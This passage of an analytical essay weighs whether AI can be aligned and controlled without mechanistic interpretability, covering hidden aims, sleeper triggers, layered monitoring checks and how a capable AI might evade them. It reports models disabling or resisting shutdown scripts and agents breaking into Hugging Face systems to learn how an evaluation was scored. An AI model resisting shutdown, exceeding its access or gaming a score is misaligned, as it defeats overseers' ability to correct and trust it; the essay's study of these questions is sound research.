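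Belrose and Pope called AIs "white boxes" for these reasons. Soares took this as a claim about understanding and replied that having the weights is very different from knowing what goes on in them. Pope answered that the point had nothing to do with interpretability, because gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the network.

Being able to start again is especially valuable because a developer can change one part of the training data, retrain from the same starting weights with everything else fixed, and attribute the difference in behaviour to that change. Parents and governments can't repeat a childhood or a decade with one thing changed. Researchers also deliberately train models with a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to test which remedies remove it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls such models "a testing ground for iteration", as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment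 isn't solved*. These experiments can quickly produce a lot of interventional knowledge. But researchers who plant a flaw know what to look for, which isn't true when a flaw arises by accident.

Byrnes objected that the argument assumes future AIs will resemble today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. If an AI kept learning as a brain does, reading the morning newspaper would change it, and earlier experiments on it would be open to question. Belrose disagreed and replied that developers could include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. That seems sensible for a week's learning, but Byrnes was more worried that an AI's values might change over years in a job, which is harder to test in advance.

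Defenders of the view sometimes use "control" in a weak sense. They counted jailbreaks as a way of controlling AIs, and one explained that this is because a human carries out the jailbreak. By this definition, a model is under control both when its developer trains it to refuse a request and when a user tricks it into complying. This may be a fair reply to people who fear an AI that nobody can influence, but it means that a model can be easy to control even though what its developer taught it did not last.

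Belrose and Pope also argued that training would remove hidden aims. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, they wrote, gradient descent "will notice this", because it could improve performance by taking apart the plotting circuits and reusing them. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* pointed out in reply that gradient descent improves a model's score regardless of the goal behind its answers. A model that answers well in order to help has the same loss as one that gives the same answers in order to be deployed and do something else later.

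Belrose and Pope could answer that plotting wastes capacity. This is plausible for a plan that sits unused while the model works, but less so for an aim that leads the model to pursue a high score, because removing that aim might also make the model perform worse. How much of the network a hidden aim would take up, and whether training would recover that capacity, are empirical questions that neither side's reasoning settles.

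For AIs more capable than humans, Belrose and Pope proposed that each controllable generation could help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this would work if each generation could ensure the next was aligned in a fairly strong sense. But if developers could only put enough safeguards around an AI to get useful work from it without disaster, it might behave well only until its tasks became too hard for people to oversee, and nobody could trust it to build its successor. Sam Marks agreed and asked for an argument beyond the feeling that iteration ought to work. Marks hoped to find one in a further document that Belrose and Pope had promised on the pessimists' arguments.

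### What good behaviour reveals

Soares also objected to treating good behaviour in training as evidence of what a model has learned. If someone successfully bred squirrels to reproduce well, one wouldn't expect them to invent birth control, and their not doing so would be little evidence of what much cleverer squirrels might do. Similarly, an AI might know what people want without caring about it, and the difference might not show in the situations that training covers.

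He gave the example of an AI trained to reproduce the thinking of the mathematician John von Neumann. Even if it learned to do so perfectly, it might reason, as von Neumann might have in its place, that it is not human, that strangers are using it for their own purposes, and that it should work out what it wants before helping them. Its different motives and circumstances could lead it to conclusions its developers didn't want.

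Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay, which Soares admitted he had only skimmed. He thought the squirrels were another bad analogy with evolution. He and Belrose had argued that human values are easy for a model to learn and to use in its decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation. This at least addresses whether the AI would care. But if wanting to help people and wanting their approval fit the training equally well, it matters which is easier for a model to adopt, and showing that human values are easy to learn doesn't answer that.

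Barnett and colleagues' reply about the coworker's cookies is more general, since anyone could raise the same doubt about any person. How much good behaviour should reassure us depends on how often a model with a hidden aim would reveal it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model with one would reveal it in 2% of tests. Such a model would have about a 13% chance of passing 100 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the probability that it has a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 1.5%. If a model with a hidden aim would never reveal it before it could succeed, the probability stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

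The doubt is more serious for AIs than for coworkers, because nobody knows how often an AI with a hidden aim would slip, and a more capable one might slip less. Good behaviour is evidence that shaping has worked, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often such an AI would slip, which cannot be estimated from the good behaviour itself.

Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. In July 2026, without any human knowing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) concludes from the incident that AIs are "already out of control". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents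 took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation they were taking was scored. This is far from plotting to kill everyone, and it shows that AIs do sometimes misbehave where people can see it. But the agents were also pursuing a score in ways their developer hadn't intended, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to them until a week after it had ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

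## The view that partial understanding helps but does not settle the matter

Neel Nanda, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, used to think it was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In May 2025, soon after Amodei published his case for seeing inside models, Nanda explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he had changed his mind. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural methods will be highly reliable against a superintelligence without a breakthrough. He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

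### The same standard for both kinds of method

Nanda was once persuaded by much the same argument as Amodei, that a deceptive AI could fake its answers far more easily than the computation behind them. He now calls this an "isolated demand for rigor" because it holds behavioural tests to a strict standard but not interpretability. A clever model can fool behavioural tests, but interpretability has serious problems too, even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Networks pack many features into the same neurons, the tools for separating them make errors, and there are no known correct answers to check explanations against.

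Behavioural methods can also do much more than ask a model whether it is honest. Researchers can edit a model's chain of thought so that it seems to have already concluded that nobody is testing it. They can ask many copies that cannot coordinate the same question and look for contradictions, or tempt the model with a chance to misbehave. Nanda is most hopeful about reading the chain of thought, because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps.

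Some readers thought Nanda was too generous to these methods. One pointed out that they had worked well on research models that nobody had trained hard to seem friendly. Companies put much more effort into how their chatbots come across, so a commercial model's answers may reveal less about its aims than its internals do. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had chosen methods that might work despite such training. Another reader noted that testing could not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gave identical answers in every test. Interpretability has an advantage here because the two models would still differ inside, but someone would have to recognise what the difference meant.

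Nanda therefore recommends combining many imperfect checks. Suppose each check misses 20% of deceptive models. If the checks fail independently, only 4% of deceptive models will get past two of them, and less than 0.1% will get past five. If they all fail on the same models, five checks are no better than one. Interpretability is valuable because it probably fails in different cases from behavioural tests. But a superintelligence that knew about all five checks might evade them together, so Nanda expects this approach to help mainly with the powerful systems that come before superintelligence.

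### How much of a model one would have to explain

Researchers who find a circuit for deception have evidence that the model can deceive, but if they don't find one, they may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of the model they would need to understand to rule one out, whether 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run their explanation instead of the model, which would leave out any deception circuit in the other 0.1%. If the explanation worked well enough, it could do research or oversee the original model while people worked on understanding the rest. Another participant agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it dealt with.

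One common way to measure these percentages is to replace part of a network with the explanation and check how much of the network's performance survives, averaged over many inputs. An explanation that matched the model on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and failed completely on the last would score about 99.9%. If the model deceived people on one prompt in a million, the explanation could leave this out and still get that score. A high score could therefore give someone good reason to use the explanation in place of the model, as the reader suggested, but not to conclude that the original model was safe.

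A further reply pointed out that even the replacement might not be safe. When a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, the exact strengths of the features may carry information that nobody has noticed, and some features may not quite mean what their labels suggest. A 99.9% explanation might also be a very long list of rules of thumb that each make sense alone but have unknown effects together. But the main worry in this reply was that researchers wouldn't get anywhere near 99.9%.

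Charbel-Raphaël (2023) attacked the field more broadly in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, but that a model rebuilt from features that captured only 65% of the variation in its activations would be very poor. He also considered a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger. Researchers who trained an autoencoder on text without the trigger would find no feature for deception, however carefully they looked.

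### The pragmatic turn

By late 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress, including their own, had disappointed them, and near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. They suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main behaviours, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb. Interpretability's successes have come from studying the clear structure, and the team is willing to ignore the rest or try to limit its effects. That approach is reasonable for explaining a model's usual behaviour, but rare failures may well come from the tail.

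The team now starts from a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as being able to tell whether future models are aligned. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that should show progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only when those fail. Those who would rather follow their curiosity can do so for about two weeks before they have to look for a proxy task. A safety audit at Anthropic encouraged the team, because a simple steering vector worked there even though nobody fully understood the model.

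An investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the approach in practice. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and the researchers told it that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. But when the researchers read its chain of thought, the model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. They added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then complied every time, so they stopped without examining its activations.

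This is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in Gemini. It doesn't show that the same instruction would work on other models. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given that instruction. Nanda's team could only guess at the reason, because it had no access to those models' internals.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and miss any real deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that supports the new approach, treats this as the approach's main risk, since the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the further it may drift from the goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is more critical, calling the approach "quietly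 broken" while acknowledging the appeal of judging interpretability tools by a measurable result when time seems short.

The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but it doesn't think that is necessary for AGI to go well. It also no longer believes that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

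### Looking above the circuits

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers have been studying models at the wrong scale. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and a driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that AI models are complex systems of the same kind, and that the exact steps behind a model's decision may not exist.

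They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone could keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured everything the model did, a far smaller model could presumably have done the job. Like Barak, they expect a short explanation to leave out unusual cases, where they say safety failures often happen. This is a strong argument against trying to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but researchers may only need to look up the part relevant to their question, as a lawyer does with the tax code.

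Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and strengthen or suppress them to change how a model behaves. They point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour very little, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised. They say that working with representations has already made models more honest and harder to attack. This approach still involves looking inside the model, so they object to only one kind of interpretability.

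Their point about unusual cases also counts against their own approach, because a pattern across many neurons is itself a summary. *Interpretability through two lenses* proposes an even more general approach of searching for laws of AI like those that relate the temperature and pressure of a gas. A commenter replied that people can jailbreak an advanced model with a one-sentence rhyme, and that any method averaging millions of parameters into a single number would miss this.

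Cognitive scientists have a different reason for working at a higher level. Before they could observe brains closely, psychologists learned about mental processes from people's mistakes and reaction times, and Ku and colleagues think similar methods can reveal how language models work. For example, the probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%. If someone gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, anyone can detect the error without knowing the weather. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules like this, in much the same way as people's do. In another experiment, models chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they wrote out their reasoning first, but sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether when they didn't. A developer could use this result to decide when to rely on a model's choices without knowing anything about its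 circuits.

Ku and colleagues see this work as a complement to studying a model's internals, since a departure from the ideal answer shows where a lower-level explanation is needed. They also distinguish what a system can do (competence) from what it does in a particular test (performance). A model may fail a reasoning test because of the question's wording. It may also fail to show a dangerous ability for that reason, so a reassuring result can be misleading.

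### Systems with no shortcut

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that anyone will ever fully explain a neural network at any level. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he compares networks to free markets because both develop an order that nobody designed. He also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A formula can give the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without adding them one by one, but a computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. Ball suspects that neural networks are powerful partly because they can use such processes. He expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, but possibly never perfectly so.

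*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) applies the idea to safety. Ecologists may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. The essay argues that, similarly, only coarse predictions about an advanced AI can be reliable, and that safety plans should be simple, such as limiting what the AI can do. Its cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, which almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted. The essay attributes the project's failure to irreducibility, but a neuroscientist it quotes made a different criticism, calling the simulation "radically premature".

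A commenter called Erik replied that safety may require only coarse predictions. Nobody can predict every move of AlphaZero, the chess program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. A simpler example is a program that does a complicated calculation with real numbers and then squares the result. Running the program may be the only way to find the answer, but anyone can tell beforehand that it won't be negative.

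Even with irreducibility, therefore, it may be possible to learn from a model's internals that it will never do some particular thing, though this isn't guaranteed. If it isn't possible, testing can't establish it either, because running a model shows what it does only in the situations someone has tried.

### Research without a use in mind

In his original essay, Charbel-Raphaël claimed that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that this is the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. He raised a similar objection to the pragmatic turn. Nanda's team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and Ngo asked what Newton or Darwin would have achieved if they had considered only plans that would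 produce results that soon. In his later review, Charbel-Raphaël admitted that he had been too dismissive of the value of understanding.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice, where craftsmen around 1600 sold reading spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a telescope. The Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could show distant ships, but he then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. David Bau, who studies the inner workings of language models, thinks researchers should be as curious about what thinking is. A reader objected that Galileo was hoping to settle great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and edited the essay.

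These stories have the opposite bias to Yudkowsky's stories of failed missions, since people remember the curiosity that paid off. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It is also uncertain whether the benefits of such research would be for safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives an example from 2013, when two researchers invented a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a better classifier. That made AI more capable, but not necessarily easier to control.

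In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives a reason more closely tied to safety. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Gao thinks developers who know why an alignment method works can better predict which changes might break it, and so whether it will still work on future AIs very different from today's. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation, but takes this as a sign that those measures can track the field's progress for a long time to come.

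A commenter replied that full understanding is impossible, even for someone who looks up only the part of a model they need. To be certain of the answer to a single question, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network could change it. The commenter saw little difference between settling for less than certainty and taking the pragmatic approach. Gao would start with small models and use the findings to understand larger ones. Much work remains on small models. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

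## What the shaping of people shows

People raised children and trained apprentices for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was. They still do, and hardly any of them could explain how a brain turns a lesson into a habit. This suggests an argument that developers can manage without such knowledge too:

1. Teachers, parents and employers change how people behave, and some of the changes last.
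2. They know almost nothing about the neural mechanisms that produce the behaviour.
3. So mechanistic understanding is not necessary for shaping behaviour.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. But it should reassure developers only if the changes are reliable and an AI resembles a pupil in the ways that make teaching work.

### Skinner's pigeons

In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave a scientific version of the argument. He used "theory" to mean an explanation of behaviour that appeals to events at some other level, such as changes in the connections between nerve cells, or mental events such as expecting food. He thought that such explanations mostly postpone the work of explaining behaviour. Someone who says that an animal acts a certain way because it expects food still has to explain the expectation, which is probably harder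 than explaining the action. They may also feel that they have understood something, and stop looking for the conditions that make the action more or less frequent.

Skinner instead wanted to know which interventions would change behaviour. In one demonstration, he gave a hungry pigeon food whenever its head rose above a certain height, and kept raising the height. Within a few minutes the pigeon was walking about with its head as high as it would go.

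He also taught ten pigeons to match colours. Each bird faced three keys, the middle one lit red or green. When the bird pecked it, the outer two lit up, one red and one green, and the bird could earn food by pecking the one that matched. When Skinner began to reward correct matches only about once a minute, one bird found an easier way to get all its food. It pecked the middle key only when that key was red, and then pecked the red outer key. The equipment still recorded a high rate of correct matches. Skinner corrected the bird by rewarding it for a while for choosing the opposite colour, which it could not do by pecking only red keys, and then rewarding matches again. After that it matched both colours.

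Skinner found the false solution and removed it without any theory of the pigeon's brain. But the keys could show only four patterns of colours, so he could check what a bird did with every one. Even then, birds that matched well failed after a small change, when all three keys lit up at once. A language model is used in far more than four situations. Skinner did not claim that his experiments proved theories unnecessary, and he admitted that doing without them altogether might be too much to expect.

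### Schooling and rewards

Pupils who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this might be because cleverer children stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies whose methods avoid this problem, covering 615,812 people. Studies that compared people with different amounts of education, after adjusting for their childhood scores, gave a gain of about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year. Studies of changes in the law, such as a 1960s Norwegian reform that added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places, gave about 2.1 points a year. The largest estimate, 5.2 points, came from comparing children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school, who can be almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.

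The gains from changes in the law were about as large at age 71 as at 18. In the studies that controlled for childhood scores, the gain fell from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Nobody had tested whether the large gains around the birthday cutoff lasted into adulthood.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could only list possible reasons for the effect. Schools might teach material that is on the tests, or train pupils to think abstractly or to concentrate. So governments have produced a change that lasts for decades by passing laws, without knowing the psychological mechanism, let alone the neural one.

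It is less clear what the lessons changed. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* challenges the 1.2-point estimate. Childhood tests measure ability imperfectly, so some children are cleverer than their scores suggest. If they stay in education longer and do well on later tests, the analysis will attribute ability they already had to their education. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at 70. People with more education scored better because of particular skills, not higher general ability. If this is right, the lessons had a lasting effect, but on a narrower range of abilities than the word "intelligence" suggests. The researchers could find this out without brain scans, but they needed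 ten tests to do it. An ordinary school report might have shown only that the pupils had improved.

Contingency management, a treatment for addiction, is closer to Skinner's own methods. Clinics give patients something of value, such as a voucher or the chance to win a prize, each time they meet a goal. According to *Treatment of stimulant use disorder*, the goal is most often a drug-free urine test. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* reports that 18 of 22 studies found a significant effect on abstinence from stimulants. About 76% of the patients who received the treatment did better than the average patient in the comparison groups. The paper also describes contingency management as the only treatment that has reliably increased abstinence from stimulants in more than 30 years of randomised trials, which would give it a better record than any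 drug that acts on the brain directly.

Evidence about what happens after the payments stop is mixed. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites an analysis in which rewarded patients were more likely to be abstinent a year later than patients who had received other treatments. But *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* describes a trial with 14 patients in which the longest period of abstinence averaged 8.4 weeks with rewards and one week without. After the rewards ended, five patients relapsed, generally within the first week.

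These clinics test patients for drugs rather than relying on what they report, and the tests depend on knowing how the body processes drugs. That knowledge is mechanistic, though it concerns something much simpler than how a brain produces craving. A test also only detects drugs taken in the last few days, so the clinics have to keep testing.

### Fines and prison visits

A fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. Those centres had averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine. The average rose to about 16 while the fine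 was in force, and was about 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average went from 10 to 9 and then 8 over the same periods.

The contract had not mentioned lateness, so parents could only guess what the centre might do if they were late too often. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine led parents to think a small charge was the worst that could happen, and that they still thought so after the fine ended. The study was small, and the researchers accept that a very large fine would probably have worked. The rule that penalties reduce bad behaviour therefore holds over some range, like the formula for the height of a plant, and the centres could not tell from the rule itself that they were outside that range.

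"Scared Straight" programmes take teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine American experiments with 946 participants and found that the programmes did more harm than doing nothing. The team reached the same conclusion in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2022). When they left out one study with poor randomisation and another that had lost many participants, the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high among teenagers who took part as among those who did not. If 30% of teenagers would have offended without the programme, about 42% would offend after it, although the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

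*Scared Straight programmes*, from MMU PERU, a policy evaluation unit at Manchester Metropolitan University, points out that nobody knows why the visits did harm. The latest trial dates from 1983. Still, the comparison with teenagers who stayed at home was good enough evidence for Petrosino and colleagues to advise against the programmes. Randomised trials can therefore show that an attempt at shaping has failed without showing how. But the attempt has to fail on some participants first, so trials don't help when even one failure would be unacceptable.

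### Trained animals that stopped doing as they were taught

Keller Breland worked on pigeon experiments with Skinner in the early 1940s. He and Marian Breland then started a company that trained animals for shops, zoos and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) report that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species by rewarding the behaviour they wanted. They also describe failures that Skinner's approach had given them no reason to expect.

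They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. The pigs learned quickly and worked eagerly. After weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. In the end a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon that had learned to put one coin in a box spent minutes rubbing two coins together when it had to deposit both, even though this earned it nothing.

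The Brelands trained chickens to play a kind of baseball from inside a cage. A chicken pulled a loop that swung a small bat, and it got food if the ball reached the back fence. One day the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, and the chickens ran onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and nobody had rewarded them for chasing it.

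The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the animals drifted from what they had learned towards their species' natural ways of getting food. Pigs root in the ground, and rubbing may help a raccoon remove a crayfish's shell. The Brelands concluded that nobody could adequately predict or control an animal's behaviour without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and how it lives in the wild. CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* records her memory that Skinner at first thought they were abandoning his approach, though they later made up with him.

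These people had shaped behaviour successfully for 14 years and came to believe that they needed more understanding, but of the kind that comes from watching pigs rather than examining their brains. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) later gave another explanation based on behaviour, describing the same failures in terms of a different kind of learning. The animals had begun to treat objects that came before food as if they were food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that came before their meal.

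The failures do give us a reason not to judge a system by how well it has behaved so far. The pigs had worked properly for weeks, and the chickens would have seemed perfectly trained to anyone who saw them only in the cage.

### What a child brings to the lesson

A reward works only on a learner that already wants it. Pigeons work for food because they are hungry, and praise works on children because they like approval. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?* that teaching depends on many drives that people are born with, and that an AI need not share them. A baby's brain already contains whatever makes it respond to kindness, punishment and example as humans do, even though the baby doesn't yet behave like an adult. An AI given the same teaching would respond differently.

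Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man as evidence that upbringing can't do everything. They say it failed because human nature was less malleable than the Soviets thought. In this example, as with the Brelands' pigs, inborn drives interfered with shaping. An AI with no instinct to root or to put itself first might be easier to train in those respects. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that when the Brelands' training failed, they could at least draw on centuries of observations of pigs, while no such record exists for a new AI model.

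However, models trained on human text may have picked up human dispositions from it. The AI faults that Barnett and colleagues called human rather than alien are consistent with this idea. For example, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, it was expressing views that a real person had held. If models are like people in this way, methods that work on people may also work on models.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can imitate a trait without having it, as when it imitates drunken talk without being drunk. The example is less convincing for kindness than for drunkenness. If a model did what a kind person would do in every situation, it would hardly matter to the people it dealt with whether it was only imitating. The important question is whether the imitation would continue when circumstances changed, and the example doesn't help to answer it. Human text also includes the words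 of cruel and dishonest people, so a model that inherits human dispositions inherits theirs too, and developers still have to make sure that the right ones prevail.

### The culture that condemns interest

Barnett and colleagues use the example of a child who learns to condemn lending at interest to show how predictable the results of upbringing can be. They give no historical evidence for it, but it is plausible, partly because it is an easy case. Everyone in the child's life agrees that such lending is wrong, whereas a language model learns from text by moneylenders as well as by people who condemn them. The child also grows up to live in the same culture, so the prediction is about circumstances much like those in which they learned the rule, and doesn't cover what they would think after ten years in a city full of banks.

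The prediction is also about what people will believe, not what they will do. A farmer who thinks charging interest is immoral might still charge it in a bad year. Someone else might follow the rule in a way its teachers didn't intend, by selling grain at a higher price to buyers who pay next year without ever thinking of the difference as interest.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's Soviet example, a culture also tried to pass on its values, but failed. One reason may be that children can learn to condemn a particular practice from the people around them, while the New Soviet Man had to want different things. Some of what developers want from a model, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, is like the rule about lending. Getting a model to care about people's interests when nobody is checking may be more like the Soviet project. Neither side offers data on how often such attempts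 succeed.

### Understanding of another kind

The second step of the argument is only that teachers know little about neural mechanisms, and they still know a great deal about their pupils. A teacher who sees a child staring out of the window can guess whether the child is bored or worried, and respond accordingly. Teachers were once children, so they can also ask themselves what they would have felt.

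*Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* links this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance explains and predicts what people do from their beliefs and desires, without knowing the mechanism underneath. Philosophers call the everyday knowledge people use to do this "folk psychology". Skinner wanted to keep it out of science, but it is hard to do without. For example, Gneezy and Rustichini explain the effect of the fines by what parents believed the day-care centre would do.

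The example of teachers therefore shows that people can shape a mind with an understanding of it that isn't mechanistic. That is enough for the argument's conclusion, but it gives no support to a developer who hopes to shape a system without understanding it at all.

A developer could reply that the intentional stance works on AI models too. Nanda's team stopped Gemini from disabling its shutdown script much as a teacher might have, by reading the model's reasoning and giving it a clearer instruction. But people learned to understand minds from other people, and models can differ from people in ways that nobody would guess. For example, GPT-4 counted thirty letters more accurately than twenty-nine, which someone who treated it as a person would not expect.

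Folk psychology is not very reliable even with people. It would have led most of us to expect the fines and the prison visits to work. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* accepts that people's understanding of one another is "partial, provisional, and often wrong". It argues that societies hold together anyway because people keep correcting each other, through praise, disapproval, punishment and exclusion, and through apologies that repair the damage.

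### When correction works

According to the same essay, such correction works only under certain conditions, including a rough equality of power. Disapproval and exclusion matter to people because everyone depends on others and no single person can overpower the rest. Correction fails when power is too unequal, as when an authoritarian regime silences its critics. An AI much more capable than people might be able to ignore or resist correction. Another condition is time. Human societies developed their ways of passing on values over thousands of years, and AI developers will not have that long.

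Parents have almost complete power over a baby and most of them raise it successfully, so equality can't be quite the right condition. For this reason, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* that AI researchers should learn from caregivers. She says most theories of morality assume independent adults who trade off their interests, whereas care is often very unequal, and carers ask for nothing in return and come to treat the other's interests as their own. Every generation has had to produce new, intelligent and independent beings who share its values, and caregivers have somehow managed it.

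So it may be enough that the one correcting is not the weaker side. Developers are in that position today, since they can retrain or delete a model. They also have much more access to a model than anyone has to a child's brain, which may make up for some of the missing time. If an AI were more capable than its developers, they would be the weaker side. Children also eventually become stronger than their parents, but this takes many years, and by then they live among many other adults who can restrain them.

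Gopnik also thinks that a truly intelligent AI would need the freedom to question its developers' values and sometimes reject them, which many developers don't want. Good parents raise children who can do this, because the children will live in a different world. Barak wants an AI to comply with a written specification, and would consider a model that had outgrown its developers' values a failure. Gopnik credits the success of care partly to the abilities that children bring to it, including an ability to understand other minds, so her proposal also depends on what the AI is like.

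Deception is harder to deal with than inequality because it can prevent correction from working even between equals. Some people learn to appear responsive to disapproval while they go on exploiting others. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* therefore argues for some interpretability after all, enough to tell whether an AI is accepting correction or only appearing to. That is much less than a complete account of how the AI works.

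People manage to live with liars without examining anyone's brain. An employer can't establish that a new treasurer is honest, so the firm might require a second signature on large payments and have an outside auditor check the accounts. Developers can take similar precautions with an AI. These precautions limit what a dishonest treasurer can do and uncover some thefts afterwards, but they don't show that the treasurer is honest. They would also fail if the treasurer could forge the second signature and fool the auditor. People fear that an AI more capable than those who check it could get around precautions in similar ways.

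### What the comparison settles

Like ordinary AI training, schools refute the first claim about necessity, that nobody can shape a system at all without mechanistic understanding.

The second claim, that nobody can shape a system reliably without understanding it, depends on how reliable the shaping has to be. If a modest average benefit is enough, schooling refutes the claim as a general statement about minds, because its benefits can last for decades, through jobs and events that no teacher could have prepared for. But about a quarter of the patients in the addiction trials did no better than the average patient who had not received the treatment, and nobody would accept that failure rate in a system that could help someone build a weapon. Teachers and clinics also have the help of human drives and a lifetime's familiarity with people. The claim could still be true of AI systems in high-stakes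 uses.

Trials on people count against the broadest form of the third claim, that without understanding nobody can verify that shaping has worked in untested situations. Someone who has studied a school reform in half of a country's towns has good grounds for expecting similar results in the rest, even without knowing how the reform works, but much weaker grounds for expecting them in a very different country. The claim still holds for situations that differ from the tested ones in ways that might matter, especially when nobody knows which differences matter. The Brelands, for example, had no reason to think that their chickens' behaviour depended partly on the cage, and they found out only because they wanted a better photograph.

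## What planetary motion shows about prediction, explanation and control

Parents and animal trainers change behaviour that they cannot fully explain, whereas astronomers can explain the motion of Mars very well, but nobody can change it. This suggests an argument against expecting too much of interpretability, which is that understanding a model might not give developers control of it either.

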